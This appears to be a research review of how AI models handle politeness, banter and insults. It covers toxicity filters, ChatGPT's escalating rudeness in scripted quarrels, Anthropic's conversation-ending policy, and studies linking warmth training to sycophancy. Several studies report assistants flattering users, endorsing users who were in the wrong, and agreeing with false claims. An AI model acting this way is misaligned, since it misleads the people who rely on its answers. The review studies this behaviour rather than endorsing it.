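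The Persian custom of taarof is difficult for models in another way. It is a ritual courtesy in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, and decline things they may want. When an Iranian taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 role-play scenarios, most of which called for taarof. The models responded appropriately in 34 to 42 per cent of the taarof scenarios, compared with 81.8 per cent for native Persian speakers, 60.0 for heritage speakers and 42.3 for non-Iranians. When the situation called for directness, the models scored 76 to 93 per cent.

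The models were usually polite even when they failed. An automatic politeness checker rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations. For example, a passenger who warmly thanks the driver but leaves without paying is polite but does not meet those expectations.

The models seem to have learned more about taarof than their English replies showed. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. Training Llama 3 on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies raised its score from 37.2 to 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' score. A model can therefore use the language of a message to infer which customs to expect, though English is little guide to whether banter is welcome.

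People sometimes mistake banter for aggression, as one participant in the same study did with hospitality. In the scenario, a host offers chocolate to a guest who has already refused it and says, "I won't take no for an answer." The participant, who was not Iranian, replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

### Friendly insults and abuse filters

There is much less direct evidence on friendly insults. Both Chinese tests offer only three labels, politeness, mock politeness and rudeness, so a model that recognized an insult as affectionate would have no correct label to choose. The closest evidence comes from abuse filters and from language models used to filter abuse.

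Many LGBTQ people use mock insults and reclaimed slurs (slurs that the targeted group has adopted for its own friendly use). Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) warned in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* that software that scores text for "toxicity" can miss this social purpose. One filter classified 7.8 per cent of the examples in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, as toxic, and another classified 31.2 per cent as toxic, although all the examples were harmless. Reclaimed slurs received the highest scores, but the filters also flagged terms of praise that are insults in mainstream English.

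Language models can misjudge posts containing slurs even when told that the writer belongs to the group the slur targets. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) gave three models this information, and none scored above 0.39 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model flags harmless posts or misses harmful ones. Asking the models to reason step by step about the writer's identity raised two of the scores to 0.47 and 0.53. These models are now several generations old.

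Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when EVALITA, an Italian evaluation campaign, set a task on recognizing reclaimed slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. One entry, *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), lists the difficulties as scarce data, too few examples of reclaimed use, and customs that vary by language and culture. Another, *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), points to training data that come mostly from outside the group the slurs target, which may teach a model that a slur is always hostile.

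Current models can also mistake much more ordinary language for hostility. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared the judgements of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among the comments that most raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged as toxic 12 per cent of those without a "you" and 51 per cent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 per cent respectively. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

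People usually address banter to someone, so this bias could make friendly insults look worse than they are. However, Yue and Vance did not find it in dialogues between people and chatbots. It may therefore matter more for a model that moderates a forum than for an assistant reading its own user's messages.

More context sometimes helps. *ToxBuster* (Yang, Maricar and colleagues, 2023) trained a filter on 194,000 lines of chat from two video games, along with earlier messages and data about the chat. The filter caught 84 per cent of toxic lines, 57 points more than the previous best system, and its flags were also more often correct. But Yue and Vance found that Haiku's errors were even more closely related to thread depth when it could see the comment being answered. The untrained small model in the court drama also did worse with the full scene than with the dialogue alone. Including extra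 context in the prompt does not guarantee that a system can use it.

A model that can detect the insult in a barbed compliment can probably also detect the affection in some insults, because both tasks require it to compare the words with the situation. This is an inference from tests of the opposite skill. The drama also provides more context, including ranks, rivalries and a page of dialogue, while the toaster remark may be a user's first message.

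### Two kinds of error

A model can mistake a joke for abuse. In *Moderating Harm* (2025), a GPT model flagged the YouTube comment "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", a common kind of exaggerated criticism. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), an older filter, Google's Perspective API, gave a high toxicity score to "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing". Among the comments that Perspective rated much more toxic than people did, 82 per cent contained profanity. An assistant that makes this error may apologise to someone who was joking, or lecture them about respect.

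The opposite error is to mistake abuse or distress for a joke. Perspective also gave low scores to some comments that people found toxic, including a threat worded as practical advice. Distress can be just as hard to recognize. After the third crash, a user might type, "Great, I'll just go and live in a ditch then, you useless toaster." The user could be exaggerating for comic effect or could be about to lose their job.

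"Comment Robert", a chatbot on the Chinese social network Weibo, replies to people's posts without being asked, sometimes warmly and sometimes harshly. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied 3,946 exchanges that users had submitted to a group called the "Robert Victims Alliance". Most of the original posts were about relationships, daily life and identity, or studies and careers. They found that Robert's casual remarks could be warm and funny but could also hide hostility under neutral or polite wording, and that the bot often failed to meet users' emotional needs. People presumably submitted the more striking exchanges, so the collection does not show how common these problems are.

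A single accuracy figure does not show how often a model will make each error, because that also depends on how many users are joking. Suppose 1,000 users type the toaster remark, 800 joking and 200 angry, and an assistant reads each group correctly 85 per cent of the time. It will mistake 120 jokers for angry users and 30 angry users for jokers. If a fault destroys people's work, 800 of the 1,000 might be angry instead. At the same accuracy, the assistant would then mistake 120 angry users for jokers, four times as many as before.

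The assistant can also discover one of the two errors more easily than the other. A user whose joke was taken seriously can say "I was kidding." Someone in distress who gets a joke in reply may close the window or type a polite "haha", and the assistant won't learn from either response that it made a mistake.

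## What do assistants do when users are rude?

Most of the fun people have with an assistant is not at its expense. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025), in *Interrogating AI*, randomly sampled 372 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Of these, 201 (54 per cent) were about playing with ChatGPT, and 47 were about practical uses such as writing and programming. The other 124 covered topics such as updates and technical faults. They sorted the playful posts into six types and counted some posts under more than one.

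| Type of play | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting: asking for its "opinions" | 62 | What is its biggest pet peeve? |
| Jesting: asking for nonsense | 49 | A conversation between a wall and a floor |
| Imitating: asking it to play a part | 44 | A cat's CV and cover letter |
| Challenging: testing its limits | 37 | Is 27 a prime number? |
| Tricking: getting around its restrictions | 27 | A hate letter to its own maker, OpenAI |
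| Contriving: asking it to invent something | 11 | A new colour |

None of the six types consists of insulting ChatGPT, although some users made a game of rudeness. One user asked ChatGPT to play a "mean girl" and then told the character that she was surely a good person deep down. ChatGPT, in character, told the user to save their pity for someone who cared. Because the user had asked for a rude character, the exchange is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats someone who is rude to it.

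People tend to post the conversations they find funny or strange, so the 54 per cent figure is a better guide to the forum than to everyday use. The posts also stop on 9 January 2023, when OpenAI tightened its restrictions on what ChatGPT would write.

More recently, Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) reports that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one, a figure from the analytics company Searchable. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Searchable analysed 8 million messages from conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between September 2025 and September 2026. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) adds that 19.1 of every 10,000 words from American users were derogatory. Chatbots received the most abuse when they failed to do what users had asked, as in the toaster example.

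Heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports a survey by the German industry association Bitkom in which only 6 per cent of 1,005 respondents said they had insulted an AI bot, much less than Searchable found. The survey relied on what people remembered and admitted, whereas Searchable examined the messages themselves and counted swearing as well as insults. Users in the two countries may also differ.

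### The pressure to answer in kind

People often answer an insult with another insult. In 2021, the linguists Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper proposed the Principle of (Im)politeness Reciprocity to describe this. Their 2026 paper, *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, restates it as a "pressure to match the perceived or anticipated (im)politeness of other participants". They compare it to keeping accounts. A polite request creates a credit, which the other person can balance by complying politely, and an insult creates a debit, which they can balance with a counter-insult. Tantucci and Culpeper see the pressure as mainly moral, because people feel that a matching reply is fair.

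People tend to follow the principle, but they depart from it for recognizable reasons. Someone who declines to return an insult may be taking the moral high ground, which works only because everyone expected retaliation. A powerful person can also fail to return a courtesy with little consequence, like a manager who ignores a junior colleague's greeting.

For some time the principle had better support for politeness than for rudeness, where Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025) acknowledged there was little evidence. In *Impoliteness reciprocity online*, they set out to test whether it holds for rudeness too. Culpeper and Tantucci found that in face-to-face disputes, rudeness tends to rise in steps, with each side roughly matching the other.

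AI assistants learn from human writing, in which people often answer insults with insults, but their developers later train them to favour polite replies. Tantucci and Culpeper call this conflict the "AI moral dilemma" and designed an experiment to see how ChatGPT would behave during a quarrel.

### ChatGPT in the car park

Tantucci and Culpeper tested ChatGPT 4.0 on five real arguments over parking spaces, which people had filmed and uploaded to YouTube as examples of "rude" or "nasty" behaviour. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT the setting and everything the people had said so far, then asked it for "the most plausible response" by one speaker to another and for an explanation of its choice. The next turn continued from what the people had really said, so ChatGPT's replies never changed the course of the argument.

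They scored each turn, human or artificial, with a formula:

Rudeness = (2 × insulting constructions) + insulting words + 1 if the turn targets "you" + scaled length

An insulting construction is a standard pattern for giving offence, such as "you" followed by an insulting noun. "Idiot" on its own scores 3, with 2 points for the construction and 1 for the word. "Fucking idiot" scores 4 because it has a second insulting word, and "you fucking idiot" scores 5 because it also names its target. The formula then adds to the score for a long turn and subtracts from it for a short one. In one of the disputes, a passer-by told a driver that her mouth was disgusting and that she ought to be ashamed. That 24-word turn scored 9.5, while another speaker's plain "No" scored −1.3.

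By the same rules, "you useless toaster" would score about 4 before the adjustment for length, whether the user was affectionate or furious. This is because the formula measures wording and effort, and Tantucci and Culpeper say it does not measure how offensive a remark seems. Wording is still some guide to hostility. They cite a study of Dutch, English and Polish in which Van Olmen and colleagues found that at least 68.5 per cent of insults of the form "you" plus a noun phrase were associated with impoliteness. Some of the rest may well have been friendly.

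ChatGPT was less rude than the people on this measure. The averages below are estimates from Tantucci and Culpeper's statistical models:

| | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rudeness score per turn | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Insulting words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Turns containing an indirect insult | 27% | 9% |

The difference of 0.53 in the rudeness scores is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.97. The gap is clearer for indirect insults, which are remarks whose rudeness the listener has to work out, including sarcasm and innuendo. In one parking dispute, a man asked the person complaining what it had to do with them, and the real complainer swore at him. ChatGPT instead wrote, "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate", implying that the man was inconsiderate. When the man threatened to smash the complainer's glasses, the real complainer swore again, while ChatGPT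 wrote, "real tough guy, aren't you?"

ChatGPT also grew ruder as the arguments went on. Its score rose by about 0.08 points a turn, or a little over one point in 15 turns. The manuscript's appendix gives a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.14 points a turn. (The main text prints the lower figure as 0.1, which must be a slip because it is higher than the estimate.) Late in one dispute, ChatGPT had one speaker call another a "speccy little gobshite" and had the other threaten to scratch his car with a key.

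ChatGPT was occasionally ruder than the real people. In one argument, a second woman joined in by saying "Excuse me" and then "Could you move please?", but ChatGPT had her say, "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone."

### Whose insults were they?

Lancaster University's press release about the study, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, says that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". In it, Tantucci says that when humans escalate, AI can escalate too, effectively overruling its safeguards. The experiment does not support so strong a claim, because nobody insulted ChatGPT. It was writing lines for angry people in a car park, as a scriptwriter would, and a plausible line for an angry driver may well be an insult.

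Tantucci and Culpeper anticipate part of this objection, stressing that they asked ChatGPT only to respond to each turn, not to reproduce the human conversations. But they asked for a particular speaker's response, and ChatGPT's explanations suggest that it treated the task as prediction. It called one of its lines "the projected reply" and discussed the speaker in the third person, as someone who could either escalate or justify himself. It defended the "war zone" line by pointing out that bystanders often step in during real confrontations.

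The rise in rudeness also has a simpler explanation than revenge. People tend to get ruder as a dispute goes on, and ChatGPT was always replying to what they had really said. If it matched the rudeness of the latest remark, its replies would get ruder too, even if its restraint never weakened. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing a model the same final insult after a short quarrel and after a long one, and checking whether the longer quarrel produces a ruder reply.

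ChatGPT may not have been much gentler than the people. The formula gives no points for sarcasm, so a speaker who replaces swearing with sarcasm gets a lower score even if the listener is just as offended. Tantucci and Culpeper warn that indirect insults are not necessarily milder, and they cite a small earlier study by Culpeper in which less conventional insults seemed more impolite. But they also link indirect insults with less rude responses in both sets of disputes, so sarcasm may sometimes calm an argument.

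The experiment shows that ChatGPT could write threats and abuse when the setting called for them, despite its training. This matters to companies that give an assistant a combative character and to users who ask for one. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how the same model would respond to a programmer who insulted it.

### Assistants speaking for themselves

Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 study of how ChatGPT replies in its own voice. Quan and Chen gave ChatGPT 4.0 polite prompts and artificially impolite ones. Its replies to the impolite prompts were less engaged, but not clearly impolite. This is a weak form of reciprocity, in which the assistant is less warm to a rude user but does not return the insult.

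If assistants do respond this way, users might not notice. Someone who types "you useless toaster" would immediately recognize an insult in the reply, but probably wouldn't notice that an explanation was two sentences shorter than it might have been.

Newer assistants may match their users' language more openly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes ChatGPT swearing more often, which the writer says other users had noticed too. This is an anecdote, and swearing at someone is different from swearing in their company. An assistant that writes "that's a hell of a bug" may be adopting the user's register without hostility.

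Assistants can also produce insults on request. A Gizmodo journalist asked ChatGPT to imagine it could answer back when people insulted it. For a user who called it a dumb robot, it first suggested, "Maybe. But at least I'm not wasting my time yelling at software." When the journalist asked for something harsher, it compared the user to a father arguing with the television. Since the harsher reply took a second request, the milder ones were closer to what ChatGPT would write unprompted, though the journalist had asked for those too.

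In all these examples, ChatGPT's reply depended heavily on its task. It was abusive when playing a driver in a car park, cutting when a journalist wanted jokes, and only less engaged when Quan and Chen were rude to it directly. Deployed chatbots can also be unpleasant to people who have not been rude to them. "Comment Robert", for example, sometimes replies harshly to people's posts on Weibo.

### Do rude prompts get better answers?

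Rudeness might also affect how often an assistant is right. *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, describes a 2025 experiment at Penn State in which Dobariya and Kumar turned 50 multiple-choice questions into 250 prompts that ranged from very polite to very rude. A very polite prompt might begin, "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a rude one, "Hey, gofer, figure this out."

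GPT-4o answered 84.8 per cent of the questions correctly with very rude prompts, four percentage points more than with very polite ones. On a test of 50 questions, that is a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar note that their sample was small and that they relied mostly on one model. They also suggest that more advanced models might ignore tone and concentrate on the question.

The prompts also differ in length and directness, so tone might matter even if the model doesn't react to rudeness itself. "Figure this out" is a short, direct command, while "Would you be so kind as to" adds words that have nothing to do with the problem. To test whether the insult itself helps, researchers would need to compare "Hey, gofer, figure this out" with a plain "Figure this out".

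In Searchable's figures, by contrast, swearing was associated with fewer resolved mistakes. 24 Канал reports that when users swore while complaining about a mistake, it was resolved by the end of the conversation in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent when users made calm, clear corrections. The mistake remained uncorrected in 35 per cent of the cases with swearing and 24 per cent of the calm ones.

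People probably swear more when a problem is hard to fix, so a lower success rate after swearing doesn't show that swearing makes assistants less helpful. Suppose an assistant fixes 50 per cent of easy faults and 20 per cent of hard ones, whatever the user's tone. If 70 per cent of calm complaints concern easy faults, the assistant will resolve 41 per cent of calm complaints. If only 37 per cent of complaints with swearing concern easy faults, it will resolve 31 per cent of complaints with swearing. These made-up figures reproduce the whole gap, even though swearing has no effect on the assistant in this example.

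Calm corrections may also contain more information. An assistant can infer from "You useless toaster" that the user is unhappy, but a detail such as "it crashes when the file is empty" helps it find the problem. A user who includes both may do just as well as one who leaves out the insult. NEWStalk 870 advises users to skip the preamble, polite or rude, and tell the chatbot exactly what went wrong, which fits this explanation.

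The two sets of results don't really conflict, because answering an exam question is a different task from fixing a mistake mid-conversation. Neither gives users a good reason to be rude. The gain in the experiment was small and came from a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and Searchable's data cannot separate the effect of swearing from that of having a difficult problem.

### Ending the conversation

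An assistant can also respond to abuse by refusing to continue. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation. *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025) describes this as a last resort, for cases in which a user keeps making harmful requests after the model has refused and tried to change the subject. The user can't continue that conversation but can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and try again.

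Anthropic's reason concerned the model itself. Roth reports in *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’* that the company said such conversations made Claude show "apparent distress". The word "apparent" matters because a model can produce text that looks distressed whether or not it feels anything.

The feature was meant for much worse behavior than the toaster remark. Anthropic expected most users never to encounter it. The typical case was a person who kept demanding harmful material, and that person might be polite. Someone who swears about a crash while asking for help with a program is still making an ordinary request.

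In October 2026 Anthropic went further and changed its rules to ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026). Anthropic said it would apply the ban only in extreme cases, when users are repeatedly cruel with no discernible purpose. It exempted common forms of frustration and pushback, dark themes in creative writing, and model testing. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *The Claude 'Ban'* (2026), the rule applies from 12 November 2026, and Anthropic enforces it mainly by ending the chat.

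Some coverage made the rule sound much broader than it is. NEWStalk 870 told its audience that Anthropic was warning users not to swear at its chatbot, but the rule exempts frustration, such as that of a user who swears after a third crash. Someone who spends an evening tormenting Claude just for the sake of it might break the rule without swearing.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits text to its models, including people who use another company's product that uses Claude. Someone who abuses an online shop's assistant may therefore be subject to Anthropic's rules without knowing that the assistant runs on Claude.

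*Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), a post on the technology site Slashdot, reports that repeated cruelty could also lead to account restrictions. According to the post, Anthropic acknowledges there is no evidence that Claude can suffer, but argues that uncertainty about AI consciousness justifies precaution. Critics reply that the policy treats software like a person.

The case for precaution is strongest when the precaution does little harm. Closing a chat with someone who is being cruel for no purpose deprives them of very little, particularly if they can open another. It does more harm when the assistant misjudges the situation, because a frightened or desperate user may insult it repeatedly while still needing its help. The exemption for ordinary frustration reduces this risk, but the assistant still has to recognize frustration.

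The accounts of reciprocity do not fully cover ending a chat, because the assistant neither returns the insult nor carries on as though nothing had happened. It is closer to a shopkeeper asking an abusive customer to leave, although the user can start a new chat right away.

### Does a machine have face to lose?

The idea that an insult creates a debt depends on the insult harming its target. For a person, part of that harm is a loss of face. An assistant also has face in Goffman's sense, as a public image of competence.

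Brown and Levinson define face as a set of wants, and it is uncertain whether an assistant wants to be liked or left alone. If it does not, an insult can lower its standing without wronging it, just as a bad review can lower a restaurant guide's standing. The company behind the assistant may mind, but the assistant would have no wounded pride to repair. Finding the fault in line 40 would do more for its standing as a helper than insulting the user back.

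Tantucci and Culpeper write of ChatGPT "expressing" impoliteness without addressing what goes on inside it. They chose the word because users often treat its output as if it came from someone in the conversation, and they cite evidence that people interpret its text much as they interpret human messages. An assistant can therefore threaten a user's face whether or not it has feelings. If it calls a user an idiot, the user may be hurt even though they know a machine wrote it.

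Reciprocity between a person and an assistant is therefore unequal. Two drivers who trade insults both have pride to defend and can both be hurt, but when a user and an assistant trade insults, only the user is known to be able to feel them. An assistant that used Tantucci and Culpeper's formula to match a user's rudeness would be equally rude but might not do equal harm. Anthropic's precaution rests on the possibility that the assistant could be harmed too.

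### From machines to people

People who swear at assistants every day might also become ruder to each other. Dobariya and Kumar found that rude prompts did better in their experiment, but they warned that insulting or demeaning language towards AI "may contribute to harmful communication norms". Their experiment could not test this, since it measured a model's answers and not how users later behaved.

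A habit of being rude to assistants could spread to how users treat people, partly because assistants may not respond in kind. A person who snaps at a colleague will often get a sharp reply or a cold silence, which discourages them from doing it again. An assistant that answers every insult with patience and an apology doesn't discourage the user in this way. Someone who gives orders to a patient assistant all day could come to expect the same patience from a junior colleague.

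People are good at changing their manners to suit the company. They shout at cars, printers and referees on television, then speak politely to the person next to them. A user who thinks of an assistant as a tool may see no connection between swearing at it and swearing at a colleague. The connection might be stronger for users who treat the assistant as a companion, or for children who are still learning to ask for things politely.

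Searchable's data cannot settle the matter either, because what people type to chatbots does not show how they speak at home or at work. Even if people who are rude to chatbots were also rude to their colleagues, they might have been rude to begin with. A convincing test would randomly assign people to assistants that respond to insults differently, such as by apologising, ignoring them or objecting, and then measure how those people treat others over the following weeks.

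## Does a deferential style make an assistant less honest?

A deferential assistant praises, hedges, apologises and avoids contradicting the user. If a user's own change to line 40 causes a crash and the user blames the assistant, it might apologise for a mistake it didn't make.

### Politeness, warmth and agreement

Polite wording, warmth and agreement are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same reply. Polite wording is saying "Could you check line 40?" instead of "Check line 40." Warmth is friendliness and concern for the person, as in "Three crashes in one evening sounds miserable." Agreement is accepting what the user claims, for example that the assistant caused the crashes.

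Warmth, politeness and sycophancy can each occur without the others. Suppose a user blames the assistant for crashes that the user's own change caused. The reply "Three crashes in one evening sounds miserable. They come from your change to line 40" is warm but disagrees with the user. "Correct. My fault" is curt but sycophantic, because it falsely agrees. It still needs to be tested whether training an assistant to be polite and warm also makes it more likely to agree with users who are wrong.

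Some measures of sycophancy make it hard to test whether a deferential style makes an assistant less honest, because they already include warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines "social sycophancy" as excessively preserving the user's face, which a model can do through empathy or indirectness as well as agreement. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), *ELEPHANT* scores models on four dimensions: validation, indirectness, framing and moral. In *FIGS* (2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues object that this approach can count deserved sympathy as a failure. A warm model would then score badly even if everything it wrote was true.

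*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a paper on a questionnaire for rating AI replies, found that people tended to see empathy and sycophancy in the same replies. The most useful experiments therefore measure whether a model's statements are correct, or score its warmth separately.

### How to rate a bad poem

Brown and Levinson's theory predicts that speakers will soften bad news, but it doesn't predict which words they will choose. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built a mathematical model that does. In their model, a speaker wants to be informative, to be kind, and to be seen as having a certain mix of those two aims. The speaker gives each possible remark, w, a score:

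U(w) = ω_inf · U_inf(w; s) + ω_soc · U_soc(w) + ω_pres · U_pres(w; φ) − C(w)

The three ω values are weights that show how much the speaker cares about each goal. The other terms are as follows:

- U_inf is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener, after hearing the remark, gives to the speaker's real opinion, s.
- U_soc is how good a rating the listener expects after hearing the remark.
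- U_pres is the natural logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the mix of aims, φ, that the speaker wants to project. A φ of 1 means purely informative and 0 means purely kind.
- C is the cost of the remark, which is higher for longer ones.

The probability of choosing a remark is proportional to exp(αU), where α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

Suppose Bob recites a poem and asks Ann what she thought. Ann thinks it deserves zero out of three hearts, and she wants to be both informative and kind. For people with both aims, Yoon and colleagues estimated weights of 0.36 for being informative, 0.11 for being kind and 0.54 for self-presentation. The listener's reactions below are made up, and the example leaves out the penalty for longer phrases.

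| Ann's remark | Chance Bob gives to zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Chance Bob gives to the intended mix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −1.29 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.50 | −0.80 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.20 | −1.66 |

The score for "It wasn't terrible" is 0.36 × ln 0.20 + 0.11 × 1.4 + 0.54 × ln 0.50, which comes to −0.80, the highest of the three. If α is 3 and these are Ann's only options, she will choose it about 77 per cent of the time.

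Ann hedges mainly because she wants Bob to see that she is trying to be both honest and kind. In a version of the model without this self-presentation goal, Yoon and colleagues estimated weights of 0.54 for being informative and 0.46 for being kind. With those weights and the same reactions, "It was terrible" scores 0.02, ahead of "It wasn't terrible" at −0.23.

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read twelve scenarios like Bob's and chose what the speaker would say, either "was" or "wasn't" followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, people chose more phrases with "wasn't". The full model explained 97 per cent of the variation in people's choices. Other versions explained nearly as much, but only the full model reproduced the strong preference for "wasn't terrible"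 and "wasn't bad" about the worst work.

Ann's hedge, "It wasn't terrible", is false if she thinks the poem was terrible. Bob may guess what she means, but in the example he is much less likely to understand her than if she had said it outright. So polite wording can mislead even without open agreement.

The model also makes kindness and honesty conflict more than they need to. It counts a remark as kind only to the extent that Bob ends up thinking better of his poem. Ann's remark doesn't count as any kinder if she mentions how long he worked on it or suggests how to fix the second verse. Yoon and colleagues note that real speakers have far more than eight phrases to choose from, and that a definition of kindness that included future effects might explain why honest criticism can be kind.

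### Language models and the poem test

Zhao and Hawkins gave language models the eight-phrase experiment from this study. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, went further and estimated the weights that would best explain models' choices. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on similar scenarios, with ratings from one to five stars.

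When given no goal, the models tended to favour appearing informative. This tendency was stronger in models that reasoned before answering, with φ about 0.2 higher. Murthy and colleagues then told the models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. The models put less weight on being informative and more on self-presentation, and φ dropped sharply towards kindness. These shifts were larger than those seen in people given the same goals.

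Murthy and colleagues had predicted that sycophancy would look like this, with high weight on appearing kind and low weight on informing the listener and actually being kind. A little reasoning made the pattern stronger, so reasoning does not reliably protect against flattery. It may even help a model follow an instruction to flatter.

They also trained two small open models on two sets of preference data and tracked how the weights changed. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of preference data. A developer who wants an assistant that flatters less may therefore get limited results from changing the preference data alone.

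### What raters reward

Sycophancy may come partly from the raters who choose between replies during training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) suggest that raters may unintentionally reward warmth over correctness. They cite evidence, including research by Sharma and colleagues first released in 2023, that such training can teach models to put users' satisfaction ahead of the truth.

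However, raters do not always reward warmth and agreement together. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits raters favoured in three collections of human preferences. A trait has a positive score if raters tended to choose the reply with more of it, and a negative score if they tended to reject that reply.

| Trait of the reply | MultiPref | General arena data | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
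| Friendlier tone | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | −0.36 | 0.29 | −0.08 |

Raters in MultiPref liked friendly replies and disliked false agreement. Raters in the arena data were almost indifferent to friendliness but favoured false agreement. A developer could therefore reward friendliness without rewarding false agreement. These figures don't show how much training on either dataset would change a model, because a trait can score highly even if it rarely distinguishes two replies.

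In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode shows that a flattering model can reach the public, but not whether warmth caused the flattery, because the update did not change warmth alone.

### What flattering advice does to people

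Flattering advice about a quarrel is harder to check than a false statement about line 40. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 11 models for advice on personal situations and measured how often they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions in 51 per cent of cases.

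Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

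One experiment with 804 people varied tone and agreement separately. Replies were either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike, and in each style some endorsed the user and others criticised them. Agreement changed how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, while tone had no significant effect on either. A neutral endorsement therefore seems to be about as persuasive as a warm one.

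Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model again, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep the model flattering. The comparison is limited because the non-sycophantic replies expressed disapproval of the user. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies for approval. All the participants lived in the United States, and norms about blame and apology may differ elsewhere.

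### Making models warmer

Cheng and colleagues showed that agreement affects users more than tone does, but not whether training a model to sound warm makes it agree more. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and factual content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

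The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated the average increase at 7.43 points.

The gap grew when Ibrahim and colleagues added false beliefs to some questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but it shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger made no significant difference, so these results give no particular reason to expect a warm model to give in more to a user who is furious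 about a crash.

One explanation is that models learn from human writing, and people who are being warm often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to produce warm language may also pick up the habit of agreeing. The rewriting may also have taught some of this agreement directly, because it added "validating language" as well as empathy and informality. Telling a user that their frustration makes sense can be honest, but it is close to telling them that they are right.

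Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether training on these conversations would harm the models regardless of tone. They rewrote the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Two stayed close to their originals, while the larger Llama model improved slightly. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had effects similar to those of warm training, but smaller and less consistent.

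### Was warmth to blame?

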